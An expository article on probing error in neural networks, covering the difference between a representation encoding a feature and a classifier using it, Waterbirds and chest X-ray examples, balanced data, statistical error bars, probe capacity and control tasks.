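# Probing error: measuring whether a representation encodes a feature, whether or not the classifier uses it

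## Encoding a feature and using it are different things

Probing error measures how much a neural network's internal activations reveal about some property of its input. A researcher freezes the network, trains a small classifier (a probe) to predict the property from the activations alone, and measures how often the probe is wrong on examples it did not train on. A low probing error means that the activations encode the property in a form the probe can extract, but the network's own decisions often don't depend on that property. Much of the confusion about probes comes from treating encoding a property and using it as the same thing.

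### The network, the head and the probe

An image classifier can be split into two parts. The first, which is nearly all of the network, turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers φ(x), called the representation. The second, called the head, is usually a single linear layer. For each class, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products to get a score, and the highest score determines the predicted class. With only two classes, one score is enough, and its sign determines the class. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) split classifiers this way in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* to judge the quality of φ(x) separately from what the head does with it.

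A feature is a property of the input with a known value for every example. In a photograph of a bird, the type of bird and the background can both be features. Waterbirds, a standard dataset in this field, consists of birds pasted onto landscapes, so both values are known. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training images waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, according to the counts in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022).

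Bird type is the core feature here because it always determines the label. Background is a spurious feature, which goes with the label in the training data but doesn't help classify a duck on a lawn. A network that had learned only backgrounds would still get 95% of the training images right. Average accuracy hides this reliance on background, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and spurious feature.

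Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe to computer vision. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network and blocked any training signal from flowing back, so that the probes measured the network without changing it. The probes predicted the same classes as the network itself. On ResNet-50, a popular image network of the time, the probes' error fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. Alain and Bengio also pointed out that a probe can predict factors other than the network's own labels, which is how most people use probes now.

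Language researchers had the idea slightly earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two papers from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

### A classifier in two numbers

A representation of just two numbers can encode a feature perfectly even though the classifier's predictions never depend on it. Let b be the background, +1 for water and −1 for land, and let c be the bird, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Suppose the representation is φ = (b, 0.1c) and the head has weights (1, 1). The score is then b + 0.1c, and the classifier predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive.

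| Background b | Bird c | φ | Score | Decision | Right about the bird? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −0.1) | 0.9 | +1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 0.1) | −0.9 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −0.1) | −1.1 | −1 | yes |

The decision always follows b. This classifier is perfect on training data where every bird sits on its usual background, but it is right half the time on balanced data, where all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. It is wrong whenever bird and background disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

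Now train a probe for the bird on the same representation. All it has to do is put its weight on the second coordinate and take the sign, and it makes no errors at all. (Looking at the head's weights would not have given the problem away, incidentally. They are equal.)

Real networks are messier than the toy head, though perhaps less so than one would expect. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a trained Waterbirds classifier's scores on whole images, on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone. The score for the whole image was close to the sum of the other two, which is how the toy head works.

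They also produced the toy example's odd combination of results in a real network. Each image stacked a handwritten digit on top of a harder picture. The lower picture determined the label, and the digit agreed with the label in every training image. The network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet when the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a linear classifier fitted to the frozen representation on balanced data identified it with high accuracy. When the lower picture was a car or a truck, the linear classifier was much less accurate at that strength of correlation.

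In the toy example so far, replacing 0.1 with 0.001 would not increase the probe's error, because the probe's weights can be as large as needed. A faint signal becomes harder to read when there is noise. Activations vary for reasons unrelated to bird type, such as pose or lighting. To imitate this, we can add noise ε to the second coordinate, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, so that φ = (b, 0.1c + ε).

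For a waterbird, the probe now errs when ε falls below −0.1, which is one standard deviation below the mean. A normal variable falls that low about 16% of the time. By symmetry, the error rate is the same for landbirds, so the probing error is about 16%. No other probe would do better, because on balanced data the first coordinate adds no information about the bird.

The probing error depends on the size of the bird signal relative to the noise. Halving the noise lowers the error from 16% to about 2%, and doubling it raises the error to about 31%. Multiplying both the bird signal and its noise by 20 leaves the probing error at 16% but changes how the classifier behaves. Its score becomes b + 2c plus noise of standard deviation 2, so the bird outweighs the background and accuracy in the worst group rises from 0% to about 69%. The head depends on the size of the bird signal relative to the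 background signal, which the probing error does not measure.

### Present, decodable, used

People say that a network "knows" or "represents" the bird type, and they can mean at least three things by it.

People who say a representation encodes a feature may mean only that the information is present, so that different birds produce statistically different representations. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines this as mutual information above zero between representation and feature, a quantity that does not depend on any probe. This is a weak condition, since the raw pixels hold at least as much information about the bird as any later layer. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but never add any. Alain and Bengio used a picture of a lion to show that more information is not always more useful. A hexadecimal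 dump of the image file contains more information than the picture, but only the picture helps someone who needs to escape the lion.

Linear decodability is the narrower claim that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the feature. Suppose the toy representation were (b, bc) instead. It would still fully encode the bird, since multiplying the two coordinates gives c, but no weighted sum recovers c for all four combinations of b and c.

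Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found something similar in RAD-DINO, a network that turns chest X-rays into representations for other classifiers to build on. They altered its representations to erase whatever a linear probe could read about the patient's sex. A linear probe's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.998 to 0.683. A probe with one hidden layer still scored 0.994, so nearly all the information about sex remained, mostly in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

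How well a probe can decode a feature also depends on how the feature is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, while probes on the same network distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

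A representation encodes a feature if a stated kind of probe can recover the feature from it, so any claim of encoding must specify the kind of probe. If the probe is linear, the feature is linearly decodable. Usage varies, and Su and Zhang use "encoding" to mean only that the feature is present.

A classifier uses a feature, or relies on it, if changing that feature alone changes the classifier's decision. In the original, noiseless toy example, swapping the bird moves the score by 0.2 but never changes the decision, while swapping the background flips the decision every time. Su and Zhang use almost the same construction to prove that a feature can be decodable without being used. Their representation has two independent coordinates, and their classifier takes the sign of only one of them.

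We can't infer how often the gap occurs from a proof that it can exist. The most direct recent evidence comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They tested for 24 patient attributes in six models' frozen representations of about 230,000 chest X-rays. For each attribute, they measured how well a linear probe could read it. They also subtracted the attribute's linear trace from the representations, refitted a linear classifier, and measured how much worse it became at detecting ten findings, such as pneumonia.

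Sex was the easiest attribute to read, at 0.942, but removing it lowered performance by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, yet removing it caused the largest drop of all 24 attributes, 0.018. These drops are all small, and the method captures only linear use, so a nonlinear probe could still read sex from the altered representations at 0.97. Still, sex ranks near the bottom of the list by performance drop, which suggests that readability is a poor stand-in for use.

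The same gap appears outside medicine. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network that predicts the next state of a physical system. A linear probe recovers the system's energy almost perfectly from the network's representation, but altering the energy value there changes the prediction no more than a random alteration of the same size. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in neuroscience. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

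Presence, decodability and use are not quite a sequence in which each claim implies the one before it. A classifier can depend on activations from which a probe recovers almost nothing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image networks trained to count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations between images no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but swapping the activations flipped the answer.

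### Why anyone wants encoding without use

Probing error does not measure whether the classifier uses a feature. It is still the right measurement for several purposes, even if use is what drives behaviour.

One reason to measure what a representation encodes is to learn whether it can be reused. Training a large network takes far more compute than fitting a new head, so a single representation often serves many tasks. Springer and colleagues argue that a good Waterbirds representation should adapt to predicting either the bird or the background, since nobody knows at training time which of them a later task will need. Askari and Golnari reused representations this way when they froze them and fitted batches of 200 new diagnostic heads. If the new head will be linear, linear decodability is the right thing to measure, regardless of how the network used the feature before.

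The distinction also matters for repair. In the toy example, replacing the head's weights (1, 1) with (0, 1) raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 100%, or to 84% in the noisy version, without changing the representation. Last-layer retraining takes this approach by keeping φ(x) frozen and fitting a new head on balanced data. When the feature to recover is also the label, the new head is the probe, so the probing error shows beforehand how much a repair can achieve.

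Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in 2022 on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in every training image. A small network trained on them had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. A new head on the same representation raised this to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on data without the colour correlation.

Later work suggests that retraining the last layer is not always sufficient, though. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical images and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) offers a reason, based on images that combine an object with a handwritten digit. The network averages its activations over the whole image just before the head, which mixes the object and digit.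 A new head can only reweight features that the representation keeps separate, so retraining reduced the reliance on the digit without removing it.

Probing can also be used to audit representations for sensitive information. Anyone who shares representations of patients' scans has to consider what other people could read from them, whether or not the original network used that information. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) describes a test of five brain-scan models, none of them explicitly trained to predict sex. A classifier on top of their representations identified the patient's sex with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each sex) of between 68% and 95%, depending on the model and dataset.

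Linear decodability is too weak a test for an audit, because an attacker can use a nonlinear probe. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a small nonlinear network could read patients' race from some of the models where a linear probe failed. An auditor using only the linear probe would have passed those models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count auditing for sensitive information among the appropriate uses of probing. They consider it inappropriate to conclude that a property is absent because a probe did badly, or that the model uses it because a probe did well.

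A probe can show that a chest X-ray model reveals a patient's race, but not whether race affects the diagnosis. People who worry about privacy usually worry about biased diagnoses too, so they may be tempted to infer the second from the first. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote that it remained unclear how to establish whether race affects the diagnosis.

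## Computing a probing error step by step

Springer and colleagues define the probing error in two steps: fit a linear probe on balanced data, then count its mistakes on fresh balanced data. Both sets of examples come from the same balanced distribution, D_bal.

Write a(x) for the value of the feature on input x. The fitting step finds the weights u with the lowest average loss ℓ over n training examples from D_bal:

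u = the w that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·φ(x), a(x))

The testing step measures how often that probe is wrong:

probing error = the probability, for a new x from D_bal, that the prediction from u·φ(x) differs from a(x)

The published formula omits φ from the fitting step. This must be a mistake, because a probe fitted without φ(x) would have no activations as input.

The fitting and testing steps use different losses. The testing step uses the 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This error works poorly for fitting because a small change to the weights usually doesn't change the number of mistakes. The fitting step therefore uses a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, which keeps falling as an example's score moves towards the correct side. If the feature has more than two values, the probe has one set of weights per value, just as the head has one per class.

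Neither step uses the classifier's own head, so replacing the head's weights with random numbers would leave the probing error unchanged. In this sense, probing error is independent of reliance. The two may still be related across networks, since training shapes the representation and the head together.

### From labels to stored activations

Every example needs a label for the feature the probe will predict and for each feature the researcher wants to balance. Waterbirds comes with these labels, but for text someone has to assign them. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied probes that monitor conversations with language models. For two of the three properties, an example's label was kept only if two language-model judges agreed with it, and a person checked 30–40% of those examples. Errors in the test labels count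 as the probe's mistakes, so if 3% of the labels are wrong, a flawless probe has a probing error of 3%.

Each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of combinations, so ten features give 1,024. In practice, researchers balance only the few features they are most concerned about, and a correlated feature that nobody labelled can still distort the probing error.

The next step is to choose a layer. Springer and colleagues use the last one before the head, but a probe can read any layer, and people often try them all and report the best. *PRISM* (2026), for instance, fitted a separate probe at every layer of several language models and kept the layer with the highest score. That layer's score will tend to look better than it should if it comes from the same examples used to choose the layer. Suppose 30 layers all have a true error of 20%, and chance moves each measured error by about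 2 points. The lowest of 30 independent measurements would be around 16%. In practice, the layers are tested on the same examples, so their errors rise and fall together, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Choosing the layer on a separate validation set and evaluating on the test set only once avoids this problem. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that its layer choice was not fully separate from the held-out probe data, so it presents the probe scores as evidence that emotion labels are recoverable, not as unbiased estimates.

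The researcher freezes the network and turns off training-time randomness, such as dropout and image distortion. They then run the network once on each example x, store the representation φ(x), and fit the probe to the stored values by ordinary regression.

### Why the data must be balanced

Suppose that bird and background agree in 95% of images, and that the representation encodes only the background. A probe for the bird can predict whichever bird usually appears with the background, and on data like this it errs 5% of the time. On balanced data the background matches the bird in only half the images, so the same probe errs 50% of the time. A probe can therefore reach 5% error on the correlated data even if the representation doesn't encode the bird.

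The probing error is less obvious when the representation encodes both features, as in the noisy toy representation from the previous section, φ = (b, 0.1c + ε), where ε has standard deviation 0.1. With balanced data, the best probe for c uses only the second coordinate, z, and errs 16% of the time.

When we fit the probe on data where b and c agree 95% of the time, background becomes evidence about the bird. Water multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19, which adds ln 19, or about 2.94, to the log-odds, and land subtracts the same amount. The second coordinate adds 20z. The fitted probe predicts "waterbird" when the sum is positive, so its threshold for z is −0.147 over water and +0.147 over land instead of zero. It misclassifies fewer than 1% of birds on their usual background and about 68% of birds on the unusual one.

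| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% correlated data | 95% correlated data | 4% |
| 95% correlated data | balanced data | 34% |
| balanced data | 95% correlated data | 16% |
| balanced data | balanced data | 16% |

The same representation can therefore get a 4% or a 34%, and neither is the probing error. The 4% is too low because it includes correct answers that the probe got from the background. The 34% is too high because it includes mistakes the probe made by relying on the background, even if the representation encodes the feature. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) similarly argues that, when decoding brain scans, the test data must be balanced for the test to be valid, and the training data must be balanced for it to have power, meaning a good chance of detecting information that is there.

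Correlated features also cause problems for probes in real models. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes for dates and other numbers attached to people and places. A probe trained to predict when people started work was better at predicting their birth year than a probe trained on birth years.

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) discusses decoding gender from brain scans. Men have about 15% more intracranial volume on average, so the decoder may succeed by measuring size when the researcher cares about local structure. The paper adds that whether a variable is a confound depends on the question, since someone who only wants accurate predictions has no reason to remove it.

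They also recommend balancing before collecting the data, where possible. Checkervarty does this for probes that detect harmful replies. In three of the four test sets, each prompt appears with one harmful reply and one harmless reply. This balances the topics without anyone having to label them, so a probe that has learned only which topics sound dangerous scores at chance.

### Splitting, fitting and repeating

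Splitting a balanced dataset can make it unbalanced again. Görgen and colleagues give a small example that is easy to check by hand.

 

In each of four scanner runs, a volunteer sees two conditions, A and B, once each. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the brain signal depends only on the order, and is 10 for the first trial in each run and 20 for the second. A and B then have the same average, 15, as they should.

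We now hold out a run in which A came first and fit a classifier on the other three. A came second in two of those three runs, so A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, and the classifier labels high values as A. In the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%. Görgen and colleagues fix this by holding out two runs at a time, one of each order, which brings the accuracy to the expected 50%. The equivalent for a probe is to make the combinations of features equally common within each of the training, validation and test sets.

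They also propose running the same analysis on the design variables, a check that takes little compute. For Waterbirds, this means giving the probe the background label instead of the activations and having it predict the bird. It should err 50% of the time, and any other result points to a fault in the split. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies this check to two confounds, testing whether sex or recruitment site alone could predict the outcome after each attempt to correct for them.

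Related examples should go on the same side of the train-test split. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of probes on robot-control models, keeps all the frames of an episode together, since a probe could otherwise do well on a test frame because it was trained on the one before. The probe's examples should also be new to the network. If a network has memorised its training images, their activations can look cleaner than those of new images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that new heads fitted on held-out data did significantly better than heads fitted on the network's own training data.

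Fitting the probe usually includes a penalty on large weights, with its strength chosen on the validation set. The penalty matters because representations have many dimensions. The ResNet-18 that Springer and colleagues used for Waterbirds produces 512 numbers per image. With fewer than 512 training images, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so its training error doesn't show whether the representation encodes the feature.

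Repeating the whole procedure shows how much the result depends on chance. Springer and colleagues repeated each experiment with four random seeds, and the standard deviation of the probing error ranged from 0.02 to 4.15 points. The network's training, the draw of the balanced subset and the fitting of the probe can each be repeated. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) reports five probes for each of four trained networks. Because these 20 runs come from only four independent networks, the analysis first averages the five probe results for each network.

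### Which score to report

The standard measure is the mean error on balanced data, which equals the average of the group errors. It can hide a probe's failure in one group. The badly fitted toy probe above has a mean error of 34% but a worst-group error of 68%. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report worst-group accuracy for most of their datasets, and in some experiments they also fit a second probe for the spurious feature.

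For one set of chest X-rays, they switched to AUROC because very few of the images showed the condition, a collapsed lung. Most of those that did also showed a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. They scored the classifier against the healthy class twice, once using collapsed-lung patients with a drain and once using those without one, and kept the lower score.

Plain accuracy is misleading when one value of the feature is rare. In *PRISM*, one probe had an accuracy of 93.83%, but always guessing the more common class would have scored 99.92%. *PRISM* instead selected layers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

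Log loss also takes the probe's confidence into account. For each example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct value, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than an uncertain one. Log loss can also be used to calculate a lower bound on how much information the representation contains about the feature. A balanced two-valued feature carries 1 bit, so if a probe's average log loss on new data is 0.6 bits, the representation contains at least 0.4 bits about the feature, sampling error aside.

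Continuous features such as positions need a different score, usually R². This is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one about 0, but the score has no lower limit because a probe that extrapolates badly can do much worse than predicting the mean. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, which used probes to predict the 3D positions of a robot's wrist and of the object it was handling, reports any score below −1 as −1.

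### Chance and sampling error

A probe that has learned nothing about a feature with k equally common values is wrong 1 − 1/k of the time, which is 50% for two values, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A probing error of 40% is therefore barely better than guessing for a two-valued feature, but for a ten-valued one the probe is right six times as often as chance.

On a small test set, a probe can appear to succeed by chance. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, cites work in which classifiers reached accuracies as high as 70% on small datasets whose two labels were meaningless. Under the binomial distribution, accuracy on 200 test examples with two classes has to exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level, according to *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*. A probing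 error of 44% or more could therefore easily be due to chance.

The standard error of a measured error rate e on n independent test examples is √(e(1 − e)/n). For an error of 20% on 400 examples, this is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, so the true error plausibly lies between 16% and 24%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

Worst-group error is noisier. If 400 test examples are split into four groups of 100 and a probe has a true error of 20% in every group, the standard error within each group is 4 points. Picking the worst of the four also biases the estimate upward, to about 24% on average.

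The formula fails in a few common situations. For example, if a probe makes no mistakes on 50 examples, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a probe with a true error of 5% would get that result about 8% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this kind of error bar for test sets with fewer than a few hundred examples. Exact binomial intervals are safer for test sets that small.

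Related test examples are another problem, since ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. The remedy is to compute the standard error over clusters of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for evaluating language models. Anthropic, where Miller works, has found that clustered standard errors on popular evaluations can be more than three times as large as naive ones.

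When two probes are tested on the same examples, a paired test can detect a smaller difference than their separate error bars suggest. Suppose one probe makes 80 mistakes on 400 images and the other makes 60. If the two error rates are treated as independent, the difference of 5 percentage points has a standard error of 2.7 points and isn't significant at the 0.05 level. But the probes may make most of their mistakes on the same images. Suppose only the first probe is wrong on 30 images, and only the second is wrong on 10. McNemar's test uses just these disagreements. Its statistic is (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the same level.

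### How much data a probe needs

The test set has to be large enough to detect the difference the researcher cares about, and the training set has to be large enough that adding more examples would not improve the probe. The first requirement is often harder to meet.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used McNemar's test to study how many test examples are needed to detect a difference in probing accuracy. They repeatedly drew test sets of different sizes and counted how often the test detected a difference, aiming for at least 80%. The accuracy gap between BERT, an early language model, and a damaged copy of it was roughly 9 to 15 points, and 256 examples were enough to detect it. BERT and the older GloVe word embeddings differed by only a few points at predicting the tense of a sentence. For that difference, 1,024 examples were too few and 4,096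 were enough. Even 16,384 examples were too few to detect a difference of about 1 point between two kinds of probe.

Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the training set, but it is best ignored. It counts the possible probes with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each as 2³² × (D + 1), when the correct number is 2 to the power 32(D + 1). For a representation of 768 numbers, the correction would raise the recommended amount of data more than 350-fold. That is more than anyone needs, so the corrected formula is no more practical than the original.

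A learning curve is a better guide because it shows where the probe's score levels off as the number of training examples grows from 10 to 30, 80 and so on. Checkervarty fitted probes on up to 590 synthetic conversations and defined saturation as the point after which no further doubling of the data raises AUROC by more than 0.01. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open language model from Google, probes for high-stakes situations saturated at 110–170 examples and probes for harmful replies at 110–350. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed 350 or more, and some were still improving at 590.

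The explanation was variety. Whichever property a probe was learning, it needed only about 7 to 11 examples of any single kind of conversation to reach half of its eventual improvement on that kind. But from one kind of high-stakes situation, the probe learned nearly everything about the others, whereas the ways of failing to follow an instruction had much less in common. Probing data for a varied feature should therefore cover its varieties rather than repeat near-identical examples.

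If the curve is still falling at the last point, the measured probing error is an upper estimate, because more data would lower it. Comparisons between features or networks should at least use the same number of training examples, or a difference in the amount of data will look like a difference in encoding.

### Rare and missing combinations

The simplest way to balance a dataset is to cut every group down to the size of the smallest. The four groups in the Waterbirds training set contain 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 images, so keeping 56 from each leaves 224 of 4,795. Izmailov and colleagues use more of their held-out data by drawing ten different balanced subsets from it, fitting a probe on each and averaging the weights.

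How the researcher discards examples also matters. Snoek and colleagues found that subsampling to remove the correlation between gender and brain size inflated decoding performance, because it tended to remove the people who were hard to classify. Randomly choosing which examples to keep within each combination of labels avoids this, because only an example's labels then affect its chance of being kept.

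Weighting keeps all the data and gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so the four groups count equally. If the Waterbirds groups above were a test set and the error were 20% in each, weighting would give a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.7 for the 224-image subset. That is as precise as a balanced set of about 650 images, far fewer than the full 4,795, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 56 images in the rarest group. Copying the rare examples has much the same effect, provided that the copying happens after the data is split into training and test sets. Otherwise the same image can end up in both.

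Sometimes one value of the feature is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with between 1 and 150 positive examples. With 1 to 10 positives, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was close to zero. They weighted the loss for their linear probes to correct for the imbalance and kept the test set balanced. Doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model helped, but increasing it ten or twenty times made the probes worse.

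Another option is to subtract the confound from the activations by regressing each activation on the confound and keeping only the residual. Snoek and colleagues found that doing this once on the whole dataset biased accuracy downward, sometimes below chance, and that the bias disappeared when they fitted the regression separately within each round of cross-validation. They prefer this method to subsampling. Its drawback for measuring a probing error is that the probe's input is an edited version of the network's representation.

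Weighting doesn't help when a combination is missing altogether, because there are no examples to weight. Suppose that there are no waterbirds on land, and that the researcher balances the rest as well as possible: half the images show waterbirds, all over water, and half show landbirds, split evenly between water and land. A probe that uses only the background can then get 75% right, so the error to beat is 25% instead of 50%. Only an error below 25% would be evidence that the representation encodes the bird.

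The better solution is to make or collect the missing examples, which the network need not have trained on. For their stacked images, Kirichenko and colleagues built validation and test sets with all four combinations in equal numbers, even where the training images had only two of them. This is easy when images can be pasted together, but finding the right patients in hospital records may take months, and some combinations may not exist.

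## Choosing the probe: how much work it may do itself

A probe that is too weak misses a feature that the representation encodes in a form the probe can't decode. A probe that is too strong can compute the feature from whatever information about the input the representation keeps, in which case a low probing error reflects the probe's computation more than the network's.

With enough training, a large image network used as a probe on raw pixels would tell waterbirds from landbirds with few mistakes, but nobody would conclude anything interesting about the pixels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) asks how to tell whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has simply learned the task. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well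 as their materials.

### A linear probe can memorise too

In high dimensions, linear probes can fit even random training labels, so they are less limited than their reputation suggests. Suppose there are m training examples with labels of +1 or −1, and each representation φ(x) consists of d numbers. A probe with weights w fits every label if w·φ(x) equals the label of each example. This gives m equations in d unknowns. If the m representations are linearly independent, which requires m ≤ d, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are.

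In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear probe can fit when there are more examples than dimensions. His formula, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates, applies to points in general position, meaning that no d of them (or fewer) are linearly dependent:

number of labellings = 2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)]

Here C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m−1. When m ≤ d, the total is 2^m, the number of possible labellings. When m = 2d, the total is exactly half that number. A linear probe on 512 numbers can therefore fit half of all labellings of 1,024 images, but only about 1% of the labellings of 1,100.

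Real representations usually give the probe less freedom than this. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) points out that general position usually does not hold when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure. The probe's freedom then depends on the number of dimensions that the data span. If the 512-number representations all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, the probe reaches the halfway point at 100 images instead of 1,024.

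Testing on held-out examples detects this kind of memorising, since a probe that has memorised random labels will misclassify about half of new images. A probe that has learned a rule of its own is a harder problem, because if the rule also works on new images, held-out examples won't reveal it.

### An unlimited probe measures the input

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and finding that the representation encodes it. The paper treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information I(T;R), the number of bits that a representation R reveals about a feature T. On this view, a probe that predicts T less well than possible gives an underestimate, so researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however large.

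They then reached the awkward conclusion that if no two inputs have the same representation, R contains exactly as much information about the feature as the input S does. Processing cannot add information, so R contains no more than S. But S could in principle be recovered from R, and since that recovery is also processing, S contains no more than R.

The assumption that no two inputs share a representation is mild, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. If it holds for an image network, an unlimited probe would find exactly as much about the bird in the last layer as in the pixels. Its error would depend only on how predictable the feature is from the input, so it would not measure anything about the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and say that we learn about language from a perfect probe rather than about representations.

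Real probes can miss information that a representation contains, as an experiment by Pimentel and colleagues showed. They probed BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best, and did the same with fastText embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's representation can't contain less information about part of speech than fastText's, since it also identifies the word. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the measured information was slightly lower for BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data and conclude that the field needs a proper definition of how easy a feature is to extract.

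### Splitting the loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show what a probe's log loss (also called cross-entropy) is made of. Let p(t|r) be the true probability that the feature has value t when the representation is r, and let q(t|r) be the probability that the probe gives. Then, averaging over examples and measuring in bits:

loss = E[−log₂ q(T|R)]

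= E[−log₂ p(T|R)] + E[log₂ (p(T|R) / q(T|R))]

= H(T|R) + KL

= H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the representation, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is I(T;R), which gives the last line. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the loss due to the probe's own shortcomings. It is zero for a perfect probe and is never negative.

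If a balanced two-valued feature has H(T) = 1 bit and a probe has a loss of 0.4 bits, the representation might contain 0.6 bits about the feature, all of which the probe uses (1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4). Or it might contain 0.9 bits, of which the probe misses 0.3 (1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4). The loss is the same in both cases, and the KL term, which is 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second, can't be calculated without knowing the true probabilities.

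Zhu and Rudzicz are a bit generous in thinking that the formula vindicates Hewitt and Liang because a low loss can come from a high I(T;R) or a low KL. A low loss still guarantees a minimum amount of information about the feature, since a probe can't extract information that the representation doesn't contain. The ambiguity is a serious problem when someone compares representations. A representation with I = 0.6 and KL = 0 has a lower loss (0.4) than one with I = 0.9 and KL = 0.4 (0.5), although it contains less information about the feature.

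If Pimentel and colleagues are right that I(T;R) hardly changes from layer to layer, then the differences in loss between layers come almost entirely from the KL term. In that case we learn little about the network from I(T;R), and the interesting quantity is how much work each layer leaves for the probe.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang estimated how much work a probe does itself by giving it a task that it could do only by memorising. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, every distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so the probe had to recognise the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

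| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
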